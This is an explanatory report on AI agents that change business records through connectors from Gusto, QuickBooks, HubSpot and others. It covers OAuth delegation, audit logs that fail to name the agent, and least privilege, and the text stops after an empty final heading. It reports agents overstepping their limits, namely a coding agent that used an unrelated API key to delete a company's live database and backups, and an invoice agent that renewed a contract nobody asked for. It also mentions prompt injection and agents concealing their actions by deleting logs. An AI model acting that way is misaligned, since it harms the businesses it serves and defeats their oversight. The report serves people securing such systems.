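# AI agents as hidden operators of business software: permissions, audit logs and tracing changes across vendors

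## How an AI agent comes to operate a company's software

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to complete a task. In an office, most of those tools are part of other companies' products. A small firm may use applications from four different vendors for its bookkeeping, incoming payments, payroll and customer records. An agent connected to all four can read, compare and change the data in them.

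Each application also keeps some record of who changed what. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, argue that companies built their controls on the assumption that people would perform the actions and auditors would review the logs afterwards. Agents do not fit that assumption well. An agent's change may be recorded under an employee's name, a system account that many programs share, or an unnamed integration. If the change is wrong, the company may struggle to establish what made it and on whose authority.

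### Claude for Small Business

A language model without tools can only advise. The user has to carry out the suggested steps one at a time, as *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes. In January 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, launched Claude Cowork, which takes over those steps. Unlike the standard chatbot, which gives a single response to each prompt, Cowork carries out multistep tasks across several applications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude for Small Business with new automation workflows* (2026).

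Claude for Small Business, an add-on to Cowork, followed on 13 May 2026. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude for Small Business*, lists the applications the add-on first connected to: QuickBooks for accounting, PayPal for payments, HubSpot for customer records, Canva for design, Docusign for contracts, and the Google and Microsoft office suites. It came with 15 ready-made workflows. On 15 September Anthropic raised the number of workflows to 43 and added 27 integrations, including the payroll application Gusto, according to Diario TI's *Claude suma automatizaciones para ventas, finanzas y marketing en pequeñas empresas* (2026).

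A workflow here is a set of written instructions that the model follows for one kind of job. Anthropic calls this a skill. Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business* describes the month-end close as an example. The user asks Claude to close March. Claude compares the transactions in QuickBooks with PayPal's settlements, matches them by amount and date, and lists mismatches, such as a missed deposit or a fee that differs. It also flags likely duplicates and expenses without a receipt. The user identifies each flagged item, and Claude writes a spreadsheet and a one-page summary for the accountant. Anthropic leaves it to the owner and the accountant to decide whether to change the books, so none of these steps has to change them.

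The payroll workflow was just as limited at first. In May it forecast 30 days of cash, ranked the overdue invoices and drafted a reminder for each late customer. A later version, Anthropic's *Plan Payroll*, adds a third stage in which Claude prepares the pay run and, if the firm uses Gusto, changes a business record by writing the approved figures into Gusto.

### From a sentence to a changed record

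An agent reads from and writes to an application through a connector, which someone first has to set up. According to Gusto's documentation, a person with full administrator rights in Gusto adds the connector in Claude, logs in to Gusto, picks the categories of data that Claude may use and authorises the link. Gusto then issues an access token, a credential that lets a program use an application without the user's password. The categories picked during setup determine the token's scope, meaning the operations and data it permits. Claude can then use the token without asking anyone to log in each time.

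Some days later, the owner types a request. Anthropic's sample begins "Get me ready for payroll on the 15th." Cowork matches the request to the payroll skill, and the model begins following the skill's instructions. It reads the bank balance and open invoices from the accounting application and the incoming settlements from PayPal, then reports whether the firm can cover the pay run. If there is a gap, it drafts reminders to late payers. It then builds a sheet of each person's hours and pay and presents each anomaly, such as a missing clock-in, to the owner as a separate question.

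Once the owner has settled those questions, the agent can enter the figures in Gusto through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Applications use MCP to offer tools that agents can find and call. Gusto runs a server that publishes 72 tools, each with a name and a short description. The `list_employees` tool only reads data. The `update_payroll` tool, which Gusto added in July 2026, edits the hours, earnings, time off, memos or payment methods in a payroll that has not yet gone out, for up to 100 employees per call.

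The model picks `update_payroll` and writes out the values to enter. Cowork sends them to Gusto's server as a short structured message, together with the token. According to release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026), such a message in the current version of the standard, dated 28 July, contains the name of the tool, the values, and a block of background data in which the sending program can give its own name and version number. A changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) states that programs "SHOULD" identify themselves this way on each request, which in internet standards means that it is strongly recommended but not required. The field identifies only the software and has no place for the person who typed the sentence or the task that led to the call.

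Gusto's server checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request. If both checks pass, the application replaces the old hours with the new ones and sends back a result. The model reads the result and chooses its next step, which might be another call, a question to the owner or a closing summary.

The call also leaves an entry in an audit log, a record of who did what in a system and when. For each tool call, Gusto, the application vendor, keeps the tool's name, a cleaned-up copy of the values, the time and a request number, but not the full conversation. The owner's sentence and whatever led the model to choose that tool and those values therefore stay with Anthropic, the agent vendor. QuickBooks and PayPal hold other parts of the request's history.

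### Who approves, and when

Anthropic's main safeguard is approval. Its launch post told business owners that they would start every task themselves and approve before anything "sends, posts, or pays". The same post said they could instead approve the plan first or, once they felt ready, "let it run end-to-end". Axios' *Anthropic wants small businesses to use Claude* reported the approval step but not these other options, and many buyers may have understood the product the same way.

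Anthropic's *Small Business* describes workflows that start in approval mode and can later run on their own schedule, once the owner trusts them. The current product page, Anthropic's *Claude for small business*, lets the user choose how often Claude asks for approval. Approval is therefore best understood as a default setting. One workflow answers sales inquiries overnight, offers meeting times and enters them in the customer records before the owner wakes up. Anthropic also promises that the permissions already set in each application still apply and that, by default, it does not train its models on business data under its Team and Enterprise plans.

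The payroll skill is stricter and instructs the model never to submit a pay run, even if the owner asks. But that rule is only a line in the instructions for one workflow. Anthropic's *Gusto* lists `run_payroll`, the tool that submits payroll, among those that Gusto's connector offers inside Claude. Eligible Gusto customers have been able to run payroll from a Claude conversation since 8 April 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *Gusto Brings Payroll Into Claude and Slack*). If an owner asks outside the workflow, Claude may therefore submit the run from the same chat window.

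Gusto's advice is more cautious than the design of Anthropic's product. Gusto tells customers to confirm every tool call by hand and never to switch on automatic execution. It also tells them not to connect any other MCP server in the same session, because payroll data could leak into another service. The payroll workflow needs accounting, payment and payroll data together, so a firm that uses it as Anthropic designed it will probably be ignoring Gusto's advice. Gusto is not entirely consistent, because its page for the connector puts the same warning below a passage that recommends using payroll data alongside email, spreadsheets and anything else the AI product can access.

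### The same pattern at other vendors

OpenAI released a comparable agent, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work for workplace automation* (2026). Twelve days later OpenAI offered it to small firms, with partners that include Intuit, Shopify and Slack (*Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program*, 2026). Its scheduled tasks can run once, at set times or when a particular event occurs, and OpenAI likewise lets the user decide when the agent must ask before acting. Gusto works with this agent too. In the sample conversation in OpenAI's *Gusto*, the user asks to run payroll, gets a summary and then tells the agent to submit.

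Application vendors are also giving AI agents more access to their software. In August 2026, Intuit expanded its QuickBooks connection in both Claude and ChatGPT beyond read-only access, according to *QuickBooks deepens partnerships with AI powerhouses* (Taylor, 2026). An agent can now create, change, send and delete invoices and add customers. Intuit's *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT* announces that running payroll and managing pay changes will come next. Oracle has opened NetSuite, its business management system, to outside AI products through MCP and lets customers build their own tools. Oracle's *Get Started with the NetSuite AI Connector Service* calls these products "AI clients", whether they assist a person or act alone, and warns that the industry has not settled on common terms.

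More than 42,000 companies have connected Gusto's server. Many of them may only use it to ask questions about their payroll, but the number suggests that connecting AI agents to business software is already common.

### A ten-person firm

In a hypothetical firm with ten staff, the office manager has administrator rights in all the firm's software and has connected one agent to its accounting, payments, payroll and customer records applications, each from a different vendor. The agent prepares payroll, chases unpaid invoices and keeps the customer records tidy. Some of these tasks run on a schedule over the weekend.

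One Monday the office manager finds two mistakes. The payroll application has the wrong bank details for an employee, so Friday's wages would go to an account the employee does not recognise. The customer records show a credit limit that is far too high for one customer, which is the amount the customer may owe before the firm stops supplying it on credit. Nobody remembers making either change. The payroll application shows the office manager's name beside the new account number, while the customer records show only the word "integration".

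Whether an agent could have done this depends on which connectors it had. Gusto's official server has no tool for changing an employee's bank account numbers, and its tool for the company's own bank account opens a separate window so that the numbers never pass through the chat. But Composio, a third-party toolkit for agents, lists a tool that adds a bank account for a Gusto employee and updates the payment method. Changing the credit limit would take more ordinary tools. Anthropic's launch set included a workflow that checks HubSpot for stale deals, duplicate contacts and missing fields, and shows the user what it found before changing anything, according to Anthropic's *How to install and use the Claude for Small Business plugin*.

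### What "hidden operator" means

If the agent made those two changes, it was a hidden operator, meaning an agent that changes business records without those records showing that it, rather than a person or another program, made the change. The phrase is descriptive, and the industry has no established term for this. Here "operator" means the agent itself, though AI companies also use the word to mean a business that deploys a model in its own product or service.

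An agent that only reads cannot be a hidden operator. Whether an agent is hidden is judged separately for each application's records, so the firm's agent might be invisible in payroll but named in accounting. An agent can be hidden even when a person approves its change. If the office manager clicked "approve" on the bank details, perhaps in a long list, the payroll record would correctly name the person who authorized the change but would not show that software had chosen and entered the details. The agent vendor's log might show that, if it is complete.

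A similar problem arises when staff use an agent that the company never approved, which Workday's *Is Your AI Leaking?* calls a shadow agent. An application may well record a shadow agent's changes under the agent's own name. The ten-person firm, by contrast, chose its agent and pays for it but cannot see it in the payroll record.

A fixed-rule integration, such as a link that copies every card payment into the books under the same heading, also changes records without a person. Labeling such a change only "integration" is tolerable because anyone can open the rule and read what it does. Acciarri and Sullivan point out that agents, unlike rule-based systems, can behave differently from one run to the next when the inputs or context change. The office manager can therefore know how the agent is set up and still not know why it raised this customer's limit on this particular weekend. Where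 an application has no connector of its own, Claude for Small Business can also reach it through Zapier, a service best known for fixed-rule automations, and the application may then record Zapier as the source of a change that the agent chose.

In prompt injection, an outsider hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as a web page or an emailed invoice. Business owners worry about this, and *What 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI* (Ochman, 2026) lists it among the questions that came up first at Anthropic's workshops. Whose instructions an agent followed is a separate question from whether the log identifies the agent. A log could clearly name a hijacked agent, and the hidden agent in the ten-person firm may have followed only the owner's instructions. Still, on Monday morning the office manager cannot tell whether the agent followed a planted instruction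 or misread an email, because both would leave the same log entry.

Finally, an agent might conceal what it did, for instance by deleting log entries or giving the user a false account of its work. But an agent can be a hidden operator without concealing anything. It may even have told the office manager about both changes in a weekend summary that nobody opened. The payroll record would still carry the wrong name until the vendors changed what the connector sends or what the log stores.

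## Whose identity the agent uses

If the agent made both wrong changes in the ten-person firm, it probably used the office manager's identity in payroll and, in the customer records, a different identity shown only as an "integration". An action's principal is the person, organisation or program whose authority the action rests on. An application usually identifies the principal from the credential sent with a request, and an agent can get that credential in four main ways.

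| Arrangement | Whose rights apply | Who appears to be acting | What revoking access stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's signed-in browser session | All the user's rights in that application | The user | The agent and the user, until the user logs in again |
| Delegated access | The part of the user's rights that the scope covers | The user, sometimes with the agent's name attached | The agent's connection, while the user keeps working |
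| Shared service account | The account's rights, whoever made the request | The account, or an unnamed integration | Every user and task that relies on the account |
| The agent's own identity | The rights an administrator gave the agent | The agent | That agent, in every application that relies on the identity |

An agent that controls a browser clicks and types in pages where the user has already logged in. It needs no access token of its own, so no token scope limits what it can do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, a login standards body, warns that such agents bypass the controls on applications' programming interfaces. Telling their actions from the user's is nearly impossible. A similar problem arises when an employee gives an agent a password or runs it under their own account on a laptop. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post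 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticises both habits because they make it hard to hold anyone accountable for a transaction. Stopping an agent that has the password requires changing the password as well as logging out.

In delegated access, an agent acts with authority passed to it by a named user. The office manager set this up when connecting Claude to the payroll application. The user remains the principal, but the token's scope limits what the agent can do. That scope may still be broad, because the office manager is an administrator and can delegate many permissions.

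A service account belongs to a program, and many users or tasks often share it. Its credential is often an API key, a fixed string that the program sends with every request. NIST points out that such a key does not prove identity, since anyone who has it can use it. The "integration" in the customer records would fit this arrangement. Replacing the key would stop the agent and every other program that uses it, so a firm may hesitate to replace it.

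An agent with its own identity can run a weekend task without using an employee's identity. Its permissions do not depend on any particular user's, so an administrator may give it more access than some of the people who send it instructions have.

### From the consent screen to the token

Delegated access usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. MCP connections use a version called OAuth 2.1. In the ten-person firm, a typical grant would work like this:

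1. The agent's software, which OAuth calls the client, sends the office manager's browser to the payroll vendor's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The request contains the client's identifier, the scope it wants and a return address.
2. The office manager logs in on the vendor's page and approves the scope on a consent screen.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the return address with a one-time code.
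4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. OAuth 2.1 also makes the client prove that it is the program that started the process, so a stolen code is useless by itself.

The server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. This lets a task run under a user's name while that user is asleep.

The application may know which client requested the token, but that is weak evidence of which agent acted. MCP originally relied on a registration method that let any program register itself with a server and receive an identifier. South warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer. Even a reliable identifier may show only that the request came from Claude Desktop, and every other Claude Desktop user's requests would carry the same identifier.

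MCP's authorisation rules also cover only the connection between the client and the MCP server. When that server calls another application, it needs a separate credential, and according to South, developers often build this step their own way. The agent's name may be lost at this step even if the original token contained it.

### Token exchange and the "act" claim

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another that suits a different application. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token makes the program indistinguishable from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token can record both the user and the program acting for them.

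Suppose the office manager has logged in through a central login service and the agent needs to update payroll. The agent's software sends the authorisation server the office manager's token, labelled `subject_token`, and the agent's own token, labelled `actor_token`. It can also name the target application and the scope it wants. The server validates both tokens and applies its policy on who may act for whom. The office manager's token can inform this check through an optional claim, `may_act`, which names a party allowed to act for the user. If the request passes, the server issues a new token for the payroll application. This token can have a narrower scope and a short life, such as the 60 seconds in one of the standard's examples.

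The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://payroll.example.com",
  "sub": "office.manager@example.com",
  "scope": "payroll.write",
  "exp": 1796430000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "payroll-agent@example.com"
  }
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement by the issuer about the token. The issuer (`iss`) made the token for the payroll application (`aud`). The token expires at the time in `exp`, given in seconds since 1970. The subject (`sub`) is the office manager, and the actor (`act`) is the agent using the manager's authority.

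A payroll application that ignores "act" can still process the request correctly. It finds a valid token, a known user and a sufficient scope, so it changes the record and may log only the office manager's name beside the change. The issuer described a delegation, but the application has treated it as impersonation. It also cannot apply a rule such as "agents may prepare a pay run but only people may submit it", because it cannot tell agents from people. If the agent misbehaves, the application cannot block it without also blocking the office manager.

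Vendors don't have to use the claim. The actor token is optional, and Jones and colleagues note that delegation is impossible without one. Even when the client sends both tokens, the authorisation server decides whether the new token names both parties. An application that receives a token naming both may still not record the agent's name.

Token exchange also complicates revocation. Jones and colleagues describe each exchange as a one-time event that does not tie the new token closely to the old one. If the office manager withdraws the original grant, tokens the agent has already obtained through an exchange may keep working until they expire. Some systems also revoke the exchanged tokens, but the standard does not require it. Short token lifetimes limit the damage, and South suggests also capping the number of operations a credential allows, since an agent can do a lot even in a few minutes.

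### The confused deputy

The wrong person may get data even when every application checks its tokens correctly. Suppose the firm adds one shared agent to its staff chat and connects it to payroll with the office manager's token. A junior employee who has no payroll login, and so cannot open salary records directly, asks the agent what a colleague earns. The agent calls a payroll tool, and the application returns the figure because the token is valid and its scope covers salaries. The agent then posts the figure in the chat.

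Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an intermediary acting with authority that the original requester may not have for that operation. Here the agent is the deputy. The application correctly applied the office manager's permissions, but to a question the employee had asked. Nobody stole a credential, and the employee may not have known that the question was off limits.

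Giving the agent its own identity would put a more accurate name in the payroll log but would not stop the leak. Stopping it requires checking the rights of the person asking. The agent could use the junior employee's own delegated access, in which case the payroll system would refuse the request. Alternatively, a program between the agent and the payroll system could check what the employee is allowed to see before passing on the answer.

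Even this is not enough in a shared chat, where the office manager might ask a legitimate question and the whole staff might read the reply. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it on. South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will receive its output, but found no popular protocol for agents that serve several people with different rights. The crude solution is to give the agent only what its least privileged reader may see, but that would make this agent useless for payroll.

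### Microsoft Entra's three patterns

Microsoft has one of the more developed systems for agent identity. Its Entra ID service manages logins and permissions for organisations, and Entra Agent ID extends this to agents. An administrator or developer sets up a blueprint, a template for creating many agent identities. These identities have no credentials of their own, so the blueprint obtains tokens for them. Microsoft distinguishes three ways an agent can operate.

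An assistive agent works on demand for a signed-in user, often through a chat window. According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, an agent blueprint cannot open the login page itself, so the user first logs in through an ordinary client application, which passes a user token to the agent's service. The service validates that token and exchanges it for one that works in the application the agent needs.

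The agent gets only the permissions that it and the user both hold, a rule set out by Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a series for the security company Red Canary. In set notation:

*effective permissions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions*

In one example, an agent may read mail, send mail and read files, while its user may read mail, send mail and approve invoices. The agent can read and send mail for that user, but it cannot read files, because the user cannot, or approve invoices, because the agent lacks that permission. If the payroll agent were limited in the same way to permissions it shares with each user, it could not answer the junior employee's question.

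Graeber tested the pattern in May 2026 by having an agent send an email on Graeber's behalf to an outside address, with the subject "Here is your invoice". The mail system's record identified both the agent and the user, so logs can keep both identities when one vendor runs the login service and the application. The test also showed a limit of the rule, which allowed a suspicious email because both the agent and the user had permission to send mail.

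Users may have less say in this pattern than the word "assistive" suggests. *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), a tracking site's summary of an August 2026 change to Microsoft's documentation, reports that agent identities cannot open a consent screen, so administrators have to approve the delegated permissions in advance. Alice, the user in Microsoft's general guidance who consents to an agent managing her calendar, may therefore never see the full list of permissions.

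An autonomous agent acts under its own identity, usually in the background. An administrator grants its permissions directly, and they aren't limited by any user's rights. Microsoft therefore blocks agents from the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, and from permissions such as full control of all user accounts. According to its guidance, agents can hold only lower-privileged roles, but the permitted roles include Exchange Administrator, Billing Administrator and an administrator role for Dynamics 365 Business Central, Microsoft's accounting and business management product for smaller companies. An agent with one of these roles could still make a serious mistake.

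The third pattern gives an agent a user account in addition to its agent identity. The account can have a mailbox, a calendar and access to Teams, Microsoft's chat application. Microsoft recommends this pattern only when the agent must use a system that requires a user account. It advises against giving an agent an ordinary employee account, because security policies written for people do not apply correctly to agents.

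Even an account made specifically for an agent can get access meant for people. Many companies use rules that automatically add users to groups, and group membership can give access to applications. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) describes a test in which a rule covering "all member users" also matched an agent's account. An administrator who wants to keep agents out has to add a condition that excludes them.

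Administrators can revoke agents' access in Entra at two levels. Disabling a blueprint shuts down every agent made from it, which is useful in an emergency but may also stop agents that were working properly. Deleting a single agent identity leaves any paired user account in the directory. Microsoft says the account can no longer log in, but an administrator has to remove it by hand.

All of this applies only where an application accepts Entra's tokens. In the ten-person firm, the payroll vendor issues its own token to the agent's connector, so the payroll application never receives the agent's Entra identity, even if Entra manages the office manager's login.

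### Work on common standards

The ten-person firm's agent works across four vendors' applications and runs some of its tasks at the weekend, which puts it near the limit of what current standards handle well. According to South, OAuth works well when an agent stays within one trust domain, such as a company's internal systems, and the user is present. It works less well when a task crosses organisations, runs long after the user's request or serves several people at once.

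South argues that agents should stop impersonating users and instead carry tokens that name both the user and the agent. South describes several possible designs. A company could add details such as the model and version to an ordinary service account, or derive a separate identity for the agent from the user's session. Organisations could also make trust agreements with each other, or an agent could have a portable identity that it proves with its own cryptographic keys. South considers the service account with added details the most likely near-term choice for large companies. The identity derived from the user's session seems more useful for tracing a change back to the person who requested it, because it stays linked to that person. South also warns that vendors such as Microsoft and Okta are developing proprietary systems that barely work together.

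NIST took a similar position in a post in August 2026. It said agents should be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, all bound to the user or system that operates the agent. NIST considers most of the difficulties old ones and advises companies to start with existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives programs verifiable identities. It also points to newer work, such as Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents. NIST is less optimistic about consumer products, where a company has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it apart from the customer.

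In October, NIST followed this with ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for agents to have identities distinct from the people they work for, minimal and temporary access, and a record of their actions that they cannot alter. NIST accepts that current standards do not fully meet all ten. It also considers no single measure enough to solve the confused deputy problem. The defence combines delegation, minimal permissions, a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

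The principles are a starting point for guidance that NIST has yet to write. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still asking for comments in November, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires US federal agencies to use for AI.

More detailed proposals have been submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications define the "act" claim but provide no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token, or to state whether the actor is an agent or some other program. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that pass through several programs. It proposes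 six ways to record the chain, ranging from disclosing every actor to disclosing only the current one.

Both are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse unless someone renews them. The April version of McGuinness's draft expired on 1 November 2026, and the June version from Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. Vendors can experiment with these ideas now, but customers cannot yet expect two applications to record an agent the same way.

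### Would an identity for every agent be enough?

A Microsoft post on its security products says that "every single agent needs an identity" and compares this to the identification number on every car. A separate identity would help the ten-person firm distinguish the agent's changes from the office manager's and cut off the agent without locking anyone out. But it would not show who the agent was acting for or what task it had been given, just as a car's identification number does not show who was driving or where they meant to go. Surapani and colleagues make the general point that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that it may perform that action for that person or task.

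Chains of agents make this harder. The firm's agent might ask a second agent to check the timesheets, and the second might call a third. RFC 8693 can represent this by nesting "act" claims, with the current actor outermost. But Jones and colleagues tell applications to consider only the subject and the current actor when deciding on access. The earlier actors are listed only for information, so their names may help an investigator afterwards but cannot be a reason to refuse access. Prasad and colleagues also note that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain from one exchange to the next.

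Zhou and Zhang note that an agent further down the chain may keep working after the first agent has changed its plan. Its identity would be genuine and its token valid, but the task would no longer exist. They describe a research system, VERA, that can revoke a single link between two agents. It leaves a shared agent's access in place as long as another valid route of authorisation remains. This is sensible for the agent's other users, but it means that one person withdrawing permission may not stop the agent.

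Many applications have no way to represent an agent's identity. Microsoft's agent identities cannot use single sign-on, the common way to enter many web applications with one company login. Entra can automatically create accounts in other vendors' applications, but only for users and groups, according to Microsoft's *Manage assignment of agent identities to an application*. A firm could create a user account called "Payroll agent" in such an application, which is clumsy but would show that name beside the agent's changes. South describes another option, a gateway that accepts a detailed agent token and swaps it for the simple key that an older application expects. The application receives only the key, so the agent's name appears only in the gateway's log.

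One identity can also cover too many tasks. If the ten-person firm gives its agent a single identity for payroll, overdue invoices and customer records, nobody can tell from the name beside the credit limit which task changed it or who started that task. In Entra, several agents can also depend on one blueprint's credentials, and Graeber explains that anyone who obtains those credentials can authenticate as any agent made from the blueprint. In one test, an agent with a badly chosen permission added a new secret to a blueprint other than its own. So a log entry naming one agent may only narrow the search to whoever had the blueprint's credentials.

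Using a separate, short-lived identity for each task would make the entries more precise. NIST recommends that credentials last no longer than the temporary agents that use them. But the firm might not discover a wrong credit limit until months after the identity had expired, so it would need its own record of which task and which person each identity had belonged to.

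## How far an agent's permissions exceed its task

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its work requires. Ibrahim and Li (2026) add in *Overlaying Governance* that an agent's authority should come from an explicit delegation, depend on the circumstances, stay controllable when the agent passes work on, and leave a trail an auditor can check. The ten-person firm falls well short of this because its office manager, who has administrator rights in every application, has passed a broad share of them to an agent whose jobs include reminding customers to pay.

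### Four layers of permission

When someone says that an agent "has permission" to do something, they may mean any of four things:

- The user's rights: what the office manager may do when logged in to the application.
- The token's scope: the operations and data that the access token permits.
- The connector's tools: the operations that the connector offers to the model.
- The task's needs: the operations that this particular job requires.

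With delegated access, the agent can do whatever the user's rights, the scope and the tools all allow:

*what the agent can do = user's rights ∩ token's scope ∩ connector's tools*

An agent's excess permissions are those its task does not need. The application normally cannot measure the excess, because it has no record of the task.

The list of tools is a weaker limit than the scope because it applies only to programs that use that connector. Another program with the same token could call the application directly and do anything the scope and the user's rights allow.

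### Chasing overdue invoices

Suppose the firm keeps its books in QuickBooks and its customer records in HubSpot, and the office manager asks the agent to chase overdue invoices. The agent has to find the unpaid invoices, check that no payment has come in, look up the billing contact and see whether the customer has disputed the bill. It then sends a reminder and adds a note to the customer's record.

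A program that connects to QuickBooks through Intuit's standard interface asks for one or more scopes, which Intuit describes as setting the data a program can "read and update". Intuit's *Learn about scopes* lists a single scope for accounting data, `com.intuit.quickbooks.accounting`, with no read-only version. Payment processing has a separate scope, and a few others cover the user's name and contact details. HubSpot's documentation of October 2026 is more specific, showing for each type of record whether the Claude connector can read, create, update or delete it.

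| Operation | Does the task need it? | QuickBooks accounting scope | HubSpot connector for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look up the billing contact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read past emails and notes about a dispute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Email the customer about an invoice | Yes | Yes | Can log an email |
| Add a note to the customer's record | Yes | Not needed there | Yes |
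| Change or delete an invoice | No | Yes | No |
| Change bills, suppliers and ledger entries | No | Yes | No |
| Change a company's record or a sales deal | No | Customer's accounting record only | Yes |
| Publish a blog post or edit a marketing email | No | No | Yes |

The HubSpot column shows the maximum access that the connector supports. An administrator chooses which data the connector may access, and each user's own rights limit that access further. An agent that only has to send reminders could still raise a credit limit if the firm stores credit limits in its HubSpot company records. The connector's lack of a delete function would not protect the old figure, since an update replaces it.

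The accounting scope goes much further beyond the task. Intuit's *QuickBooks Online MCP Server*, which gives agents access to the same interface, offers 145 tools for creating, reading, updating, deleting and searching 29 types of record.

The QuickBooks connector that most Claude users would add is smaller, with 24 tools listed in Anthropic's *Intuit QuickBooks*. Judging by their names, four cover the reading this task needs, while seven can change the firm's records, including one that deletes invoices. But the description on the same page also mentions payment reminders, adding employees and setting base pay, none of which appears in the tool list, so an owner can't tell from the page exactly what the agent can do.

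Xero, a rival accounting application, is replacing its broad scopes with narrower ones. Under the old scopes, any program that worked with sales invoices also got access to all bank transactions, as a user complained in *Create more granular accounting scopes*. Apps created since 2 March 2026 use the narrower scopes, and older apps have until September 2027 to switch, under the policy in Xero's *Granular Scopes*. The new invoice scope still covers purchase orders, quotes and credit notes, according to Apideck's *Xero Scopes*. Xero's scopes are also additive, so when a customer reauthorises an older app, the app keeps its broad scope and gains the narrow one.

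### Connectors that gain new powers

A connector can gain new abilities after a firm has approved it. Intuit's *How to use the QuickBooks Connector in Claude* describes an earlier version that produced reports, compared the firm with its industry, imported transactions and updated the business profile. When Intuit added its invoice tools in August 2026, it told customers who had already connected that there was "no extra setup required". Intuit presented this as a move beyond read-only access, although the earlier version could already write transactions to the general ledger. Someone who had connected QuickBooks in the spring to ask about cash flow now had an agent that could delete invoices, without having made a new decision to allow it.

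HubSpot handled a similar change differently. When it gave its connector write access in November 2025, an administrator had to opt the account in and each user had to disconnect and log in again, according to HubSpot's *Take Action With Claude*. This is more trouble for customers, but it gives administrators and users a chance to refuse.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends that companies show caution similar to HubSpot's by treating a new write action as a security change and blocking it until the person responsible for the connector has reviewed it. A ten-person firm may have nobody in that role. Anthropic warns users that it does not control which tools a connector's developer offers and cannot verify that those tools won't change.

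### The argument from existing permissions

Vendors often answer worries about excess access by pointing out that the agent can do no more than its user. HubSpot says this of its connector, and NetSuite applies the permissions of the user's role. The firm has already decided what the office manager may do, but an agent working within those rights adds no new danger only if the permissions were right in the first place, stay safe when software uses them, and suit every task the office manager hands over.

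Inherited permissions do provide protection. A salesperson's agent in HubSpot can access only the deals that the salesperson can, and no prompt can make the connector show it the rest. If an administrator reduces the salesperson's rights, the agent's access shrinks too. The firm also doesn't have to maintain a second set of rules that could come to differ from the first. Ibrahim and Li favour reusing existing rules partly because agents can trigger so many actions that nobody could list all the permitted ones.

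This protection is strongest for junior staff and weakest for administrators. According to Intuit's *How do I connect an app?*, outside accountancy firms, only the primary administrator and company administrators can connect apps to QuickBooks. If the same rule applies to the Claude connector, the user's rights will rarely restrict the agent much.

Other staff may also have had excessive permissions all along. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* points out that employees collect privileges over the years, and an agent can inherit ones unrelated to its assignment. The agent did not create this problem, and the firm should clean up the employee's account, which would also protect it against the employee. But even the permissions an employee needs can exceed what the agent needs. The office manager may need to delete an invoice twice a year, while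 the agent that sends reminders never does. NetSuite's setup guide advises customers to create separate connector roles with fewer permissions than the user's normal role, and tells them never to use the Administrator role, which would let the connection delete key data.

An agent's speed is a separate problem. An employee with permission to edit every customer's record edits them one by one, and may stop when something looks odd. OpenAI's guide compares employees, who can use judgement and ask for help, with conventional software, which is fast but stops when a case falls outside its rules. An agent works at the speed of software and chooses its own steps. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* describes an extreme case at a company called PocketOS in April 2026. A coding agent ran into a credentials error in a test environment, found an API key unrelated to its task,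 and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. The case is not a pure example of inherited permissions, because the agent found the key rather than inheriting it from a user, but it shows how little time a person may have to step in.

Applications can slow agents down, for instance by limiting bulk changes or asking for confirmation. These controls add to the user's permissions, so anyone who relies on them has accepted that the permissions alone were not enough.

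The assumption that one set of permissions suits every task is the hardest to defend. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that the firm's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, a task nobody gave the agent.

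Employers accept the same risk with people. They give staff more access than any one task requires and trust them to understand the task. Giving a good model similar trust seems reasonable for a low-stakes job with an owner watching. However, only the model's reading of the request then prevents an agent asked to send a reminder from agreeing to a contract. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence and wants an independent approval before an agent makes a new commitment.

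### Access that outlasts its task

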